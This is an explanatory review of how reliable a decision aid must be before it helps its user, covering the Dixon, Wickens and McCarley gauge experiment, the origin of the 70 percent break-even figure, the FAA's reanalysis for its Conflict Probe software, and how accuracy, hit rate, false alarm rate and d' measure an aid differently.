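# How Reliable a Decision Aid Must Be to Help Its User

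## What it means for a decision aid to stop helping

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a diagnosis, alarm, cue or recommendation and leaves the final decision to that person. Examples include spell-checkers and the software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist. Nearly all decision aids sometimes err because they work from incomplete or ambiguous data, as their users do. An aid that errs can still be useful, but it can also leave its user worse off than having no aid. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long tried to find out how often an aid can be wrong before its user would do better without it.

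In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) gave 32 students at the University of Illinois two tasks to do at once. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball from reaching the edge of a box while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. A bar showed thousands and a needle showed hundreds, and the student had to add them and judge whether the total had left a permitted range that changed on every trial. On half of the trials it had, which counted as a system failure, and the student had to press a key as fast as possible. One group worked without help. The other three had an aid, a synthetic voice that spoke when it registered a failure. The voice was always right for one of these groups and right on only 60 percent of trials for the other two. The experimenters told those two groups beforehand which kind of mistake to expect.

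The perfect voice roughly halved the time students took to report a failure, from 0.82 to 0.42 seconds. Combined, the two groups with the 60 percent reliable voice were slower and less accurate at spotting failures than the students with no voice, and they also steered worse. For this gauge and these students, the voice must start to help somewhere between 60 and 100 percent reliability.

An aid's reliability is the share of all cases it gets right. The unaided baseline is how well the same kind of user does the same task without the aid, and joint performance is how well the user and the aid do together. Break-even reliability is the reliability at which joint performance equals the unaided baseline. The best-known estimate of break-even reliability is about 70 percent, which Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon drew from a review of experiments in 2007. They concluded that an aid less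 reliable than that is worse than no aid. The question is whether that claim holds.

A direct test needs several aids of different quality on one task. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley compared aids that were right 60, 85 and 96 percent of the time. The 85 and 96 percent aids helped people tell the two kinds of case apart, but the 60 percent aid did not. These results are as consistent with a break-even point of 65 or 80 percent as with one of 70 percent.

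### Hits, misses and false alarms

An alarm can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. It can sound when there is a real event (a hit) or stay silent when there is one (a miss). It can sound when nothing has happened (a false alarm) or stay silent when nothing has happened (a correct rejection). Dixon and colleagues fixed these counts in advance for the 80 trials that they scored:

| Outcome | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
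|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| Misses | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| False alarms | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Correct rejections | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| Share right | 100% | 60% | 60% |

Both imperfect aids were right on 48 of 80 trials. The aid prone to false alarms flagged every real failure (a hit rate of 100 percent), but it also flagged 32 of the 40 trials on which nothing went wrong (a false alarm rate of 80 percent). The aid prone to misses flagged 20 percent of the real failures and raised no false alarms.

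Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tasks, separates two things that these rates mix together. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, set it out for aids and people alike. A detector, human or machine, gets some amount of evidence on each trial. Real events tend to produce more of it than non-events, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity is how well the detector separates events from non-events, and the usual measure of it is

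d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A d' of 0 is guessing and a d' of 5 is close to perfect. The criterion is how much evidence the detector needs before it responds yes. A low (liberal) criterion catches more events at the price of more false alarms, a high (conservative) one does the reverse, and moving the criterion leaves d' where it was.

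The two 60 percent aids were equally good detectors with opposite criteria. A rate of exactly 0 or 100 percent has no finite z, so Dixon and colleagues counted half an error in place of none when they scored their students. Scored the same way, both aids have a d' of about 1.4.

The students were much better detectors than either. Without the voice, their average d' was 3.03, which means about 93 percent of trials correct for someone with no bias towards yes or no. It was 3.20 with the perfect voice, 2.61 with the voice prone to misses and 2.04 with the voice prone to false alarms. The groups were small, and when the experimenters compared each imperfect voice separately with no voice, only the drop to 2.04 was statistically significant.

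In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler define compliance as acting when an aid sounds an alarm, and reliance as refraining from action or precautions when it is silent. Ideally, compliance depends only on how often an alarm is true (the aid's positive predictive value), and reliance only on how often silence means that nothing is wrong. For example, a user of the voice prone to false alarms had good reason to doubt its alarms but no reason to doubt its silence.

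### Better than what?

Whether an aid helps depends on what one compares the pair of user and aid with. An employer deciding whether to provide the aid should compare the pair with the user alone. Comparing the pair with the aid alone addresses whether the user should still be involved. Comparing the pair with whichever of the two does better alone shows whether they do better together than either does alone. Break-even reliability concerns only the first comparison.

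In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call a gain over the person alone "augmentation" and a loss "impairment". They use "complementarity" only when the person and the aid together outperform either one alone, and "automation" when the aid should replace the person.

The same results can look good or bad depending on the comparison. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) analysed data from 101 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same face. They were right 75.8 percent of the time alone and 85.0 percent of the time when they first saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system. The system itself was right 97.6 percent of the time, so its users missed more than half of the improvement it could have given them.

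The gauge experiment had the opposite result. The rates at which students agreed with the voice imply that those with the false-alarm aid got about 82 percent of trials right. That is far above the aid's own 60 percent but well below the roughly 93 percent that students got alone.

In both experiments, the user and the aid together had an accuracy between that of the user alone and that of the aid alone. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) describe this as the general finding in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*. If this always held, the break-even point would be the user's own accuracy, not a fixed 70 percent, because an aid more accurate than the user would raise the user's accuracy and a less accurate one would lower it.

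That is a useful first approximation, but the gain can shrink to nothing. Wiczorek and colleagues had students search blurred images for the digit 3, with and without a coloured cue. Some of the cues had a d' of 1.93, which in that task means about 81 percent correct, well above 70 percent and better than the students did alone. But by the second half of the session, when the students had practised, they reached a d' of 1.41 without these cues and 1.46 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

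The hardest test is whether the user and aid together outperform the better of the two alone. Bartlett and McCarley call the corresponding strategy "best decides". A user who is more sensitive than the aid ignores it, a less sensitive user always defers to it, and their joint sensitivity (d') equals the higher of their individual values. The strategy is crude because it discards all the information from the less sensitive of the two, yet Bartlett and McCarley note that people with aids often fall short of it.

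The same split appears across the recent literature on generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments from 420 papers, using AI agents to find and code the studies. People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, over 1,955 comparisons. They did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone by 0.35 standard deviations, over the 171 comparisons in which the experimenters measured the AI alone. The gain over the person alone was large where the AI was stronger and absent where the person was stronger, which roughly fits the in-between pattern. Results varied so much between studies, though, that the averages are a poor guide to any single task.

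### Why an ideal user would never be harmed

The gauge result is odd because the students could have ignored the voice and done as well as the group that had none. How can extra information that people are free to ignore make them worse off?

A decision aid can't leave an ideal user worse off on average. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent decision maker always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it. Before consulting the aid, the user has some action that looks best, and she can still take it whatever the aid reports. If she switches only when the report makes another action better on average, her expected result is at least as good as before, though she may still lose in a particular case. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Graves, in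 *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the proof to evidence that is itself uncertain.

Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false, and that looking before acting is rational only as a way to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. An operator who uses an alarm to decide whether to press a key is doing this, so Ahmed and Salow's doubt matters little for ordinary aids.

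In the gauge experiment, the voice prone to false alarms stayed silent on 8 of the 80 trials, and none of those 8 had a failure. An ideal user could get those trials right by trusting the silence, and read the gauge on the other 72 as if there were no voice. At the unaided rate of about 93 percent, that user would get roughly 75.3 trials right, compared with 74.8 with no aid. An ideal user could gain the same half a trial from the miss-prone voice, because its 8 alarms were always true. The students with the false-alarm voice actually got about 65 trials right, about ten fewer than with no aid.

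Amin and colleagues turn this into an identity, which holds for squared error and some related ways of scoring decisions:

(loss of the person alone) − (loss of the pair) = (value of the aid's new information) − (penalty for using it badly).

As Good showed, the value of the new information is never negative. The person does worse with the aid than alone only when the penalty for using it badly exceeds that value, and breaks even when the two are equal. A weak aid is dangerous mainly because it offers so little that a small amount of misuse cancels the benefit.

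Bartlett and McCarley, following earlier work, divide bad use into misuse, which is acting on the aid's judgments uncritically, and disuse, which is disregarding them or giving them too little weight. Disuse of a free aid wastes its benefits, but it cannot by itself make users perform worse than they would unaided, since ignoring the aid completely is the same as not having one. Misuse can make them perform worse, as in experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues described in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009). Students monitored a simulated flight with an imperfect aid, knowing that it could err and that all their other instruments were completely reliable. Many followed the aid even when the instruments contradicted it, and those with the aid made more errors than people who had none.

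An aid can also harm users who don't trust it too much. The proof assumes that taking in the advice is no burden, and Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, reports the common view that every apparent exception to it involves a hidden burden of learning. With real aids, that burden is often easy to find. Alberdi and colleagues point out that radiologists tend to look for an explanation of every mark the software puts on a mammogram, and that pilots are under strict instructions to treat every message from a collision-avoidance system as genuine, so they can't ignore a false one. Dealing with false prompts takes time away from the search for real targets, so a user can miss something even in a case where the aid's advice was correct. In the gauge experiment, students with the false-alarm voice also did worse than unaided students at steering with the joystick, even while the voice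 was silent, which suggests that they kept looking at a gauge they could safely have left alone.

Even a fully rational user can make worse decisions with good advice if her own checking is expensive. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, give the example of a patient who may be severely ill (probability 0.1), at low risk (0.3) or someone whom treatment would hurt (0.6). Treatment is worth 3, 1 and −3 in these cases, respectively. Without advice, the decision maker pays for some diagnostic tests, and her decisions are worth 0.364 on average. Suppose an aid then identifies every severe case without error. She treats those patients, but further tests on the rest are no longer worth their cost to her, so she treats none of them and misses the low-risk patients who would have benefited. Her decisions are now worth 0.300, a fall of 17.6 percent. She is still better off overall,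 because her result after subtracting the cost of the tests rises from 0.120 to 0.300.

Whether that counts as harm depends on who has to do the checking and who lives with the decision. Chen and colleagues also prove that it cannot happen when there are only two possible states of the world, at least under their assumptions about the effort of checking. A gauge that is either in range or out of range has only two states, so a rational choice to check less does not explain why the students detected fewer failures. The remaining explanations are that the students misused the voice or that it took up their attention.

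## Where the 70 percent figure comes from

In their review *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon pooled experiments in which people did a task both with and without an imperfect aid. They wanted to know how the gain from an aid changes with its reliability, and at what reliability the gain falls to zero. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes the review's method in detail, then redoes the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

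### Wickens and Dixon's method

An experiment had to meet four conditions to enter the review:

1. Users could see all the raw data they needed. The aid had no information that its user lacked, and its presence did not restrict what the user could look at.
2. The experiment had an unaided condition and at least one condition with an imperfect aid. Wickens and Dixon ignored results from perfect aids.
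3. The published account gave enough detail to work out the aid's reliability, ideally with full counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.
4. Users met the aid's errors during training, or at least knew that it was not perfect.

Because of these conditions, the 70 percent figure does not apply to an aid with a sensor or database that its user cannot consult, or to an aid whose users believe it never errs. The gauge experiment meets all four conditions.

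The review yielded 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance. Most concerned the task the aid was meant to help with, but some concerned another task users had to do at the same time. Wickens and Dixon scored each difference by whether it was statistically significant, without recording its size. Here, "significant" means that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty.

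| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Significantly better with the aid than without it |
| 0 | No significant difference |
| −1 | Significantly worse with the aid than without it |
| 2 or −2 | Significantly better (or worse) than with another aid that itself scored 1 (or −1) |

Only experiments with several aids could produce a score of 2 or −2. For example, if people with an 80 percent reliable aid did significantly worse than people with no aid, and people with a 60 percent reliable aid did significantly worse still, the 80 percent aid would score −1 and the 60 percent aid −2. Few comparisons scored 2 or −2.

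Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line predicting the 35 scores from the aid's reliability. More reliable aids went with better results, and the line crossed zero at a reliability of 70 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the crossing ran from 63 to 77 percent, so by the review's own estimate, an aid that is right 65 percent of the time might help and one that is right 75 percent might harm.

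Later accounts disagree on how many studies supplied the 35 comparisons. Rein and colleagues give 16, but they kept nine of the studies for their own analysis and name eight that they dropped, which makes 17. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey give 22 in *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, and 20 also appears in the literature. Some of these authors may have counted papers and others separate experiments. The disagreement doesn't change the crossing point, because Wickens and Dixon fitted the line to comparisons, not studies, but it leaves some doubt about how much independent evidence there was.

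### The Federal Aviation Administration's reanalysis

The FAA wanted a threshold for its Conflict Probe software, which warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft are likely to come too close to each other. Controllers who handle flight data saw these warnings, and the agency was considering showing them on the radar controller's display as well. But controllers generally thought the software raised too many false or unnecessary alerts. Rein and colleagues looked to published experiments for a minimum accuracy to require of the software.

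Rein and colleagues kept the review's four conditions but applied them more strictly, and dropped eight of its studies. Four of these had no unaided condition comparable with the aided ones. Three compared unaided performance only with the average over several aids of different reliability, so nobody could tell how any one aid had done. The last did not report enough detail. Rein and colleagues added three other studies, two of which had appeared since 2007. They also counted every measure in an experiment as a separate comparison, whereas Wickens and Dixon had sometimes averaged several together. That gave them 34 comparisons from 12 studies.

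The main change was to measure the size of each effect. They used Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

d = (average with the aid − average without the aid) / standard deviation of performance.

A positive d means people did better with the aid. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. Unlike statistical significance, d does not grow just because more people take part in the experiment.

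The line that best fitted the 34 comparisons was

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

with reliability written as a proportion. It crosses zero at 4.64 / 7.11, or 65 percent. The last column of the table below turns each predicted d into the share of unaided users whom the average aided user would outperform, on the assumption that performance follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups.

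| Aid's reliability | Calculation | Predicted d | Unaided users outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.27 − 4.64 | −0.37 | 35% |
| 70% | 4.98 − 4.64 | +0.34 | 63% |
| 90% | 6.40 − 4.64 | +1.76 | 96% |

Taken at face value, the line predicts a small to moderate benefit from an aid that is 70 percent reliable, whereas Wickens and Dixon's line predicted none.

Individual results often fell far from the line. Reliability accounted for only 24 percent of the variation in d. The line predicts a d of 0.12 for an aid that is right 67 percent of the time, but the three comparisons at that reliability gave 0.07, 2.89 and 3.23. It predicts a large benefit of 1.05 for an aid that is right 80 percent of the time, but the two comparisons at that reliability gave slightly negative values.

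To estimate how much this scatter affects the crossing, Rein and colleagues used a bootstrap. They drew 34 comparisons at random, with replacement, from the original 34, so some came up several times and others not at all. They then fitted a new line, noted where it crossed zero, and repeated the process a million times. The 95 percent interval for the crossing ran from 39 to 72 percent. The bottom of that interval is below the 50 percent accuracy expected from tossing a coin on a yes-or-no judgement with both answers equally common.

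The interval extends much further below 65 percent than above it. A fitted line always passes through the average of the data, here a reliability of about 77 percent and a d of about 0.82, so the crossing depends on how steeply the line falls from that point. If the true slope were twice as steep, the crossing would rise only to about 71 percent, whereas a slope half as steep would lower it to about 54 percent. Most of the experiments tested aids that helped, so they constrain the slope only loosely.

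Two comparisons influenced the line especially strongly. Both came from a visual search experiment by St. John and Manes in which an aid that was right 95 percent of the time produced very large benefits (d = 5.78 and 6.46). Without these two comparisons, the crossing moved to 62 percent, and reliability accounted for 13 percent of the variation instead of 24 percent.

Rein and colleagues also tried hit rate, false alarm rate and positive predictive value in place of reliability, and found no dependable relationship with any of them. They concluded that they could not give the FAA a clear accuracy standard for the Conflict Probe, and that the agency would need to work with controllers to develop one specific to air traffic control.

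### What weakens both estimates

Nine of the 12 studies in the reanalysis were also in the original review, so the two methods arrived at crossings of 65 and 70 percent using largely the same evidence. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent estimates would be.

Another problem is that Wickens and Dixon's scores rely on significance, which depends on the size of the experiment as well as the size of the effect. Suppose an aid improves performance by half a standard deviation. An experiment with 10 people in each of two groups would find a significant difference about 18 percent of the time, and one with 64 people in each group would find one about 80 percent of the time. So the same aid would usually score 0 in the small experiment and 1 in the large one.

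Rein and colleagues list real cases of this. An aid for helicopter pilots produced a d of 0.97 in one comparison, and an aid for spotting conflicts between aircraft produced one of 1.06. Neither result was significant, so both would score 0 under the 2007 rules. An aid in a laboratory detection task produced a d of only 0.43, but that result was significant and would score 1. The rules also cap the score at 1 for any experiment with a single imperfect aid, however much the aid helped.

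The scores cross zero at the reliability where significant gains and significant losses roughly cancel out, which may not be where the average user breaks even. Small samples would flatten the line without moving the crossing if they hid gains and losses equally often, but there is no reason to expect that. If the experiments that found losses were smaller than those that found gains, for example, the scores would understate the losses and put the crossing too low.

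Cohen's d removes that problem, but both analyses also treat comparisons from the same experiment as independent. In the reanalysis, 34 comparisons came from 12 studies, and some studies supplied four or more. The same people often contributed to several comparisons, for instance one of accuracy and one of speed. If an experiment had unusual participants or an unusually hard task, all its comparisons would be skewed together. The bootstrap resampled individual comparisons rather than whole studies, so even the interval of 39 to 72 percent is probably too narrow.

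The estimate's most serious weakness is that few experiments found any harm, since a break-even point needs results on both sides of zero. Rein and colleagues counted only five studies in the 2007 review that showed statistically significant harm from having an aid on any measure. They dropped three of the five because they lacked a direct comparison with unaided performance. In their own data, nine of the 34 comparisons were negative, and only four of those were significant.

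All nine came from two studies by Wickens and Dixon's own research group. The gauge experiment supplied four comparisons, three of them negative, including the two largest losses in the set (d values of −2.23 and −2.37). The other experiment, by Dixon and Wickens, had pilots and students operate a simulated unmanned aircraft. It supplied six comparisons, all negative.

Rein and colleagues point out that without these two studies nobody could interpolate the point where the line crosses zero, because every remaining comparison was zero or positive. A line through the other 24 comparisons can be extended downwards, but it does not reach zero until a reliability of about 30 percent. None of those 24 involved an aid that was right less than 67 percent of the time, so the 30 percent figure is not a usable estimate, and the other ten studies contain no information about where aids start to do harm.

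The two studies also supplied every comparison with an aid below 67 percent. All the very unreliable aids in this data were therefore tested by one laboratory on one kind of task, a simulated flight in which the user has several things to do at once. The harm may have come from the aids' unreliability, the task, or both. One hint that the task mattered is that the 80 percent reliable aid in the unmanned aircraft study did not help either. Its d values were −0.02 and −0.33, neither significant.

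The other studies covered tasks as different as baggage screening, driving and air traffic control, and their users ranged from students to certified controllers. In seven of the 12 studies, the aided task was the only one people had. Those seven supplied 19 comparisons, and the aid helped in all of them, though not always significantly. A single line through such varied results gives a sensible break-even point only if reliability has much the same effect in every setting, and Rein and colleagues warn that it may not.

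The finding that more reliable aids tend to help more holds up reasonably well. The correlation between reliability and d was 0.49, with a bootstrap interval of 0.18 to 0.71, and it remained significant, though smaller, without the St. John and Manes results. The evidence that the line slopes upward is much better than the evidence for where it crosses zero.

### How later researchers use the figure

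Within the same year, Wickens and Colcombe published a different threshold, around 75 percent (a d' of 1.35), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (October 2007). They wrote that below this threshold, people may keep depending on an aid even though they would do better to ignore it. They cited the review by Wickens and Dixon and a 2003 experiment by Maltz and Shinar. Rein and colleagues later dropped that experiment and two others because all three compared unaided performance only with an average over several aids. The experiment therefore could not support 75 percent, or any other exact figure, as a break-even point.

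Onnasch and colleagues cited the review in 2012 for a cut-off of around 70 percent, but left out the interval. They then ran an experiment that could have confirmed the cut-off. In it, 65 engineering students flew a simulated aircraft, steering with a joystick, managing fuel and watching four gauges for malfunctions. One group had no alarm, and the other four had alarms that flagged 68.75, 75, 87.5 or 93.75 percent of the malfunctions. These percentages are hit rates, although Onnasch and colleagues call them reliability. If a cut-off of 70 percent applied here, the students with the weakest alarm should have caught no more malfunctions than those without one.

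All four groups with an alarm caught more malfunctions than the group without one, and by the last of three ten-minute blocks the four did not differ significantly. But eye tracking showed that the students with the weakest alarm spent about as much time looking at the gauges as those who had no alarm. Their early advantage in steering also disappeared as the session went on. Onnasch and colleagues took this as partial support for a cut-off near 70 percent, because the weakest alarm no longer saved its users any attention. That is a reasonable point about effort, but the 2007 review made a different claim. An aid just below the supposed threshold clearly helped students with the task it supported.

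The figure also affects which results researchers find surprising. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) reports that people found faults faster and more accurately with an explainable AI system that was right only 70 percent of the time, and treats this as unexpected given the review's break-even point of 70 percent. In one of its experiments, people using the explainable system made fewer errors than people working alone, while people using a version without explanations made about as many errors as those working alone.

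Earlier studies of how trust in an aid changes over time had mostly used aids that were at least 70 percent reliable. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) wanted to see what happens below that level, so they gave 130 people a threat detector that was right 62, 64, 66, 68 or 70 percent of the time. They describe 70 percent as the point at which automation becomes useful, and do not mention that the review's interval began at 63 percent. Four of their five detectors fall inside that interval, so by the review's estimate they could be on either side of the break-even point. Every participant had a detector, so the experiment could not show which side those detectors were on.

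Chung and Yang cite Rovira and Parasuraman's experiment with air traffic controllers to support the claim that less reliable aids damage performance. Rein and colleagues included that experiment in their reanalysis. In the comparison they took from it, controllers with a 67 percent reliable aid did about as well as controllers with none (d = 0.07, not significant).

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the figure as a range, citing the 2007 review for a "critical threshold" of 70 to 75 percent, below which an aid may be worse than none. The upper end may go back to Wickens and Colcombe. The review's own interval was almost three times as wide and extended both below and above 70 percent, so the newer range does not represent the uncertainty in the estimate, though a reader could easily take it that way.

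No newer pooled estimate of the break-even reliability seems to have replaced the two from 2007 and 2012. Rein and colleagues presented their reanalysis at a conference in 2013 as *Meta-analysis of the Effect of Imperfect Alert Automation on System Performance*, but the papers by Chung and Yang and by Zhang and colleagues cite only the original review for the threshold. The more recent meta-analyses address other questions. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled data on how often people follow an aid or check its advice against other information. People followed alarms more readily when a larger share of the alarms were true, and checked more when the aid was worse. These rates do not show whether people would have done better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues did pool comparisons with people working alone, but they did not estimate a break-even reliability.

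## Different measures of an aid's reliability

In both estimates of the break-even point, 70 and 65 percent, reliability means the aid's overall accuracy. This is one of several measures that can be calculated from the counts of hits (H), misses (M), false alarms (FA) and correct rejections (CR).

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | (H + CR) / (H + M + FA + CR) |
| Hit rate | H / (H + M) |
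| False alarm rate | FA / (FA + CR) |
| Positive predictive value | H / (H + FA) |
| Sensitivity (d') | z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) |

The hit rate concerns only real events and the false alarm rate only non-events. If events become rarer but the aid treats each kind of case as before, neither rate changes, and nor does d'. Overall accuracy and positive predictive value mix the two kinds of case, so they also depend on the base rate, the share of all cases that are real events. For accuracy, the relation is

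accuracy = base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false alarm rate).

When events are rare, the second term dominates, and an aid can be highly accurate just by staying quiet.

The table below shows this with counts for 400 cases. The first column describes an alarm that never sounds. The other columns describe one working aid, which flags 75 percent of events and 25 percent of non-events, at three base rates.

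| | Silent alarm, 5% base rate | Working aid, 5% base rate | Working aid, 9% base rate | Working aid, 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 0 | 15 | 27 | 150 |
| Misses | 20 | 5 | 9 | 50 |
| False alarms | 0 | 95 | 91 | 50 |
| Correct rejections | 380 | 285 | 273 | 150 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Hit rate | 0% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
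| Positive predictive value | no alarms | 14% | 23% | 75% |
| d' | 0 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

At the 5 percent base rate, a buyer who went by accuracy or false alarm rate would choose the alarm that never sounds, while one who went by hit rate or d' would choose the working aid. The working aid's accuracy is 75 percent at every base rate because it recognises events and non-events equally well. But its user gets about six false alarms for every true one when events are rare, and three true alarms for every false one when they are common.

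Both examples closely resemble experiments that Rein and colleagues reanalysed. In the visual search experiment by St. John and Manes, the weaker of two aids had a hit rate of 75 percent, a false alarm rate of 25 percent and a positive predictive value of 23 percent. People did much better with it than without it (d = 1.02 and 1.84), although more than three quarters of its alarms were false.

Hitchcock and colleagues gave students a cue for rare events that was right 95 percent of the time, but it detected only 40 percent of the events, and only 40 percent of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply that events made up about 4 percent of cases, so a cue that never appeared would have been right about 96 percent of the time. The students' cue significantly improved detection even though its overall accuracy was lower than that.

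Equally accurate aids can also rank differently on different measures. Two voices in the gauge experiment were 60 percent reliable. The one prone to false alarms had the higher hit rate, but only 56 percent of its alarms were true, while all the alarms from the one prone to misses were true.

### Converting accuracy into d'

The two versions of Wickens and Colcombe's threshold, an accuracy of 75 percent and a d' of 1.35, match if events and non-events are equally common and the aid is unbiased, so that it misses events as often as it raises false alarms. In that case the hit rate equals the accuracy, p, and the false alarm rate equals 1 − p. Because z(1 − p) is −z(p),

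d' = 2 × z(p).

An accuracy of 70 percent corresponds to a z of 0.524 and a d' of 1.05, and an accuracy of 75 percent to a z of 0.674 and a d' of 1.35. In *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems on Human Performance*, Swanson (2010) used an aid with a d' of 2 in a search task where half of the trials had a target. The aid was right 84 percent of the time, which matches the formula.

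Converting accuracy to d' fails when events are rare. For Hitchcock's cue, an accuracy of 95 percent would convert to a d' of 3.29, but the cue's actual hit and false alarm rates give only about 1.6. St. John and Manes's better aid was also right 95 percent of the time, but it had 95 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms, so its d' was 3.29. The reanalysis treats these two aids as equally reliable, yet Hitchcock's cue produced benefits of about half a standard deviation and St. John and Manes's aid produced benefits of about six. The tasks were different, so the gap in d' may not be the reason, but overall accuracy can't explain any of the difference because it was the same for both aids.

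A strong bias towards yes or no also makes the conversion from accuracy to d' inaccurate. Both imperfect voices in the gauge experiment were right 60 percent of the time, which would convert to a d' of 0.51. Their actual d' was about 1.4, the same as that of an unbiased aid that is right 76 percent of the time. The voices were therefore well below the 70 percent accuracy threshold but slightly above the d' threshold that Wickens and Colcombe proposed, and the students still did worse with them. The d' of 1.4 is uncertain because the calculation counts half an error where a voice made none. With ten times as many trials and the same rates, the same method would give a d' of about 2.2.

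An aid can also raise its accuracy by not answering when the evidence is uncertain. Swanson built three more aids with a d' of 2 and gave each two criteria instead of one. They answered yes above the upper criterion, no below the lower one, and "uncertain" in between. When they answered yes or no, they were right 90, 94 and 96 percent of the time. If their evidence followed the usual normal curves, the 96 percent aid would have answered yes or no on only about half of the trials. So four equally sensitive aids had "reliabilities" from 84 to 96 percent. All four improved detection. The three that could respond "uncertain" improved it slightly more, but the difference was not reliable.

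### Which measure predicts the benefit?

In Rein and colleagues' reanalysis, hit rate and positive predictive value each had a correlation of only 0.18 with Cohen's d, far from significant. As expected, aids that raised more false alarms tended to bring smaller benefits, but the correlation of −0.41 was just short of significance (p = 0.06). The fitted line crossed zero benefit at a false alarm rate of 51 percent.

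That trend depended on four of the 22 comparisons, so it is too fragile to be the basis for a threshold. Two of the four were the very large benefits from St. John and Manes's better aid, which raised few false alarms, and the other two were the large losses with the voice prone to false alarms in the gauge experiment. When Rein and colleagues removed all four, the correlation became positive (0.42, p = 0.08), which would suggest that more false alarms made an aid more helpful.

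These results include too few comparisons to show that hit rate and positive predictive value are uninformative, or that overall accuracy is a better predictor than either. Each measure had only 30 comparisons, and at that sample size a correlation of 0.18 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.5. The upper end is about as high as the correlation of 0.49 for overall accuracy. The true interval is wider still, because the comparisons were not independent.

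The measures were also confounded with the type of task. The aid helped in all seven comparisons where fewer than half of its alarms were true. In the nine comparisons where people did worse with an aid, more than half of its alarms were true, and in three of them more than 90 percent were. But those seven comparisons all came from experiments with a single task, and none of the nine did. Only experiments that change an aid's predictive value (the share of its alarms that are true) and keep the task the same can separate the two influences.

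Many of the experiments also lacked a count of correct rejections. Their aids raised false alarms, but the experimenters never defined what counted as a non-event, so Rein and colleagues could not calculate a false alarm rate for 12 of the 34 comparisons. The missing count also affects overall accuracy. In the unmanned aircraft study, one aid had a hit rate of 94 percent and a positive predictive value of 67 percent, or 16 hits for every 1 miss and 8 false alarms. Its listed reliability of 64 percent is 16 out of 25, which leaves out the times the aid correctly stayed silent. The 80 percent reliable aid in that study had 8 hits for every 1 miss and 1 false alarm, again with no correct rejections counted.

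If the experimenters had counted quiet periods as correct rejections, all the aids in that study, including those in its six losses, would have had higher reliabilities. The 65 percent crossing therefore depends partly on how researchers chose to calculate reliability.

### The Conflict Probe

That choice decides whether the FAA's Conflict Probe passes or fails. To measure the software's accuracy, FAA engineers took recorded traffic from control centres in Washington and Chicago and shifted some flights in time to create conflicts. Two aircraft were in conflict when they were less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically at the same moment. The engineers also had to decide which harmless pairs to include, and in the Chicago analysis they included any pair that came within 30 nautical miles and 5,000 feet of each other, about 11,000 pairs.

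With the better of the two settings in that analysis, the rates that Rein and colleagues report work out at roughly these counts for every 10,000 pairs:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Hits | 169 |
| Misses | 2 |
| False alarms | 521 |
| Correct rejections | 9,308 |

The software is right 94.8 percent of the time if every correct rejection counts, but its score falls to 24.4 percent (169 out of 692) if none count. For the Washington data, the best results were 96.4 and 19.2 percent, respectively. The software is therefore far above both published thresholds by the first measure and far below them by the second.

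For the same software, the Chicago result would be 70 percent if about 1,050 of the 9,308 correct rejections were counted, and 65 percent if about 800 were. Sensitivity (d') also depends on this count, because the denominator of the false alarm rate includes correct rejections. It is about 3.9 with all of them included and about 2.7 with only 1,050.

The engineers' boundaries are generous. Rein and colleagues point out that a controller would generally not be at all concerned about two aircraft 24 miles and 3,000 feet apart, so the software deserves little credit for staying silent about them. But giving it no credit for any correct silence ignores the pairs that a controller might well have worried about. Rein and colleagues propose that a correct response should count only to the extent that it gives the controller useful information. This is sensible, but applying it requires controllers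 to judge which pairs matter.

Positive predictive value avoids this difficulty because correct rejections are not in its formula. In the Washington analysis, the best new settings raised it from 10.5 to 19.8 percent, reducing false alerts from about nine to about four for every true one. A controller can understand that figure directly. However, the reanalysis found no cut-off for predictive value, so Rein and colleagues could not tell the FAA whether four false alerts for every true one was good enough.

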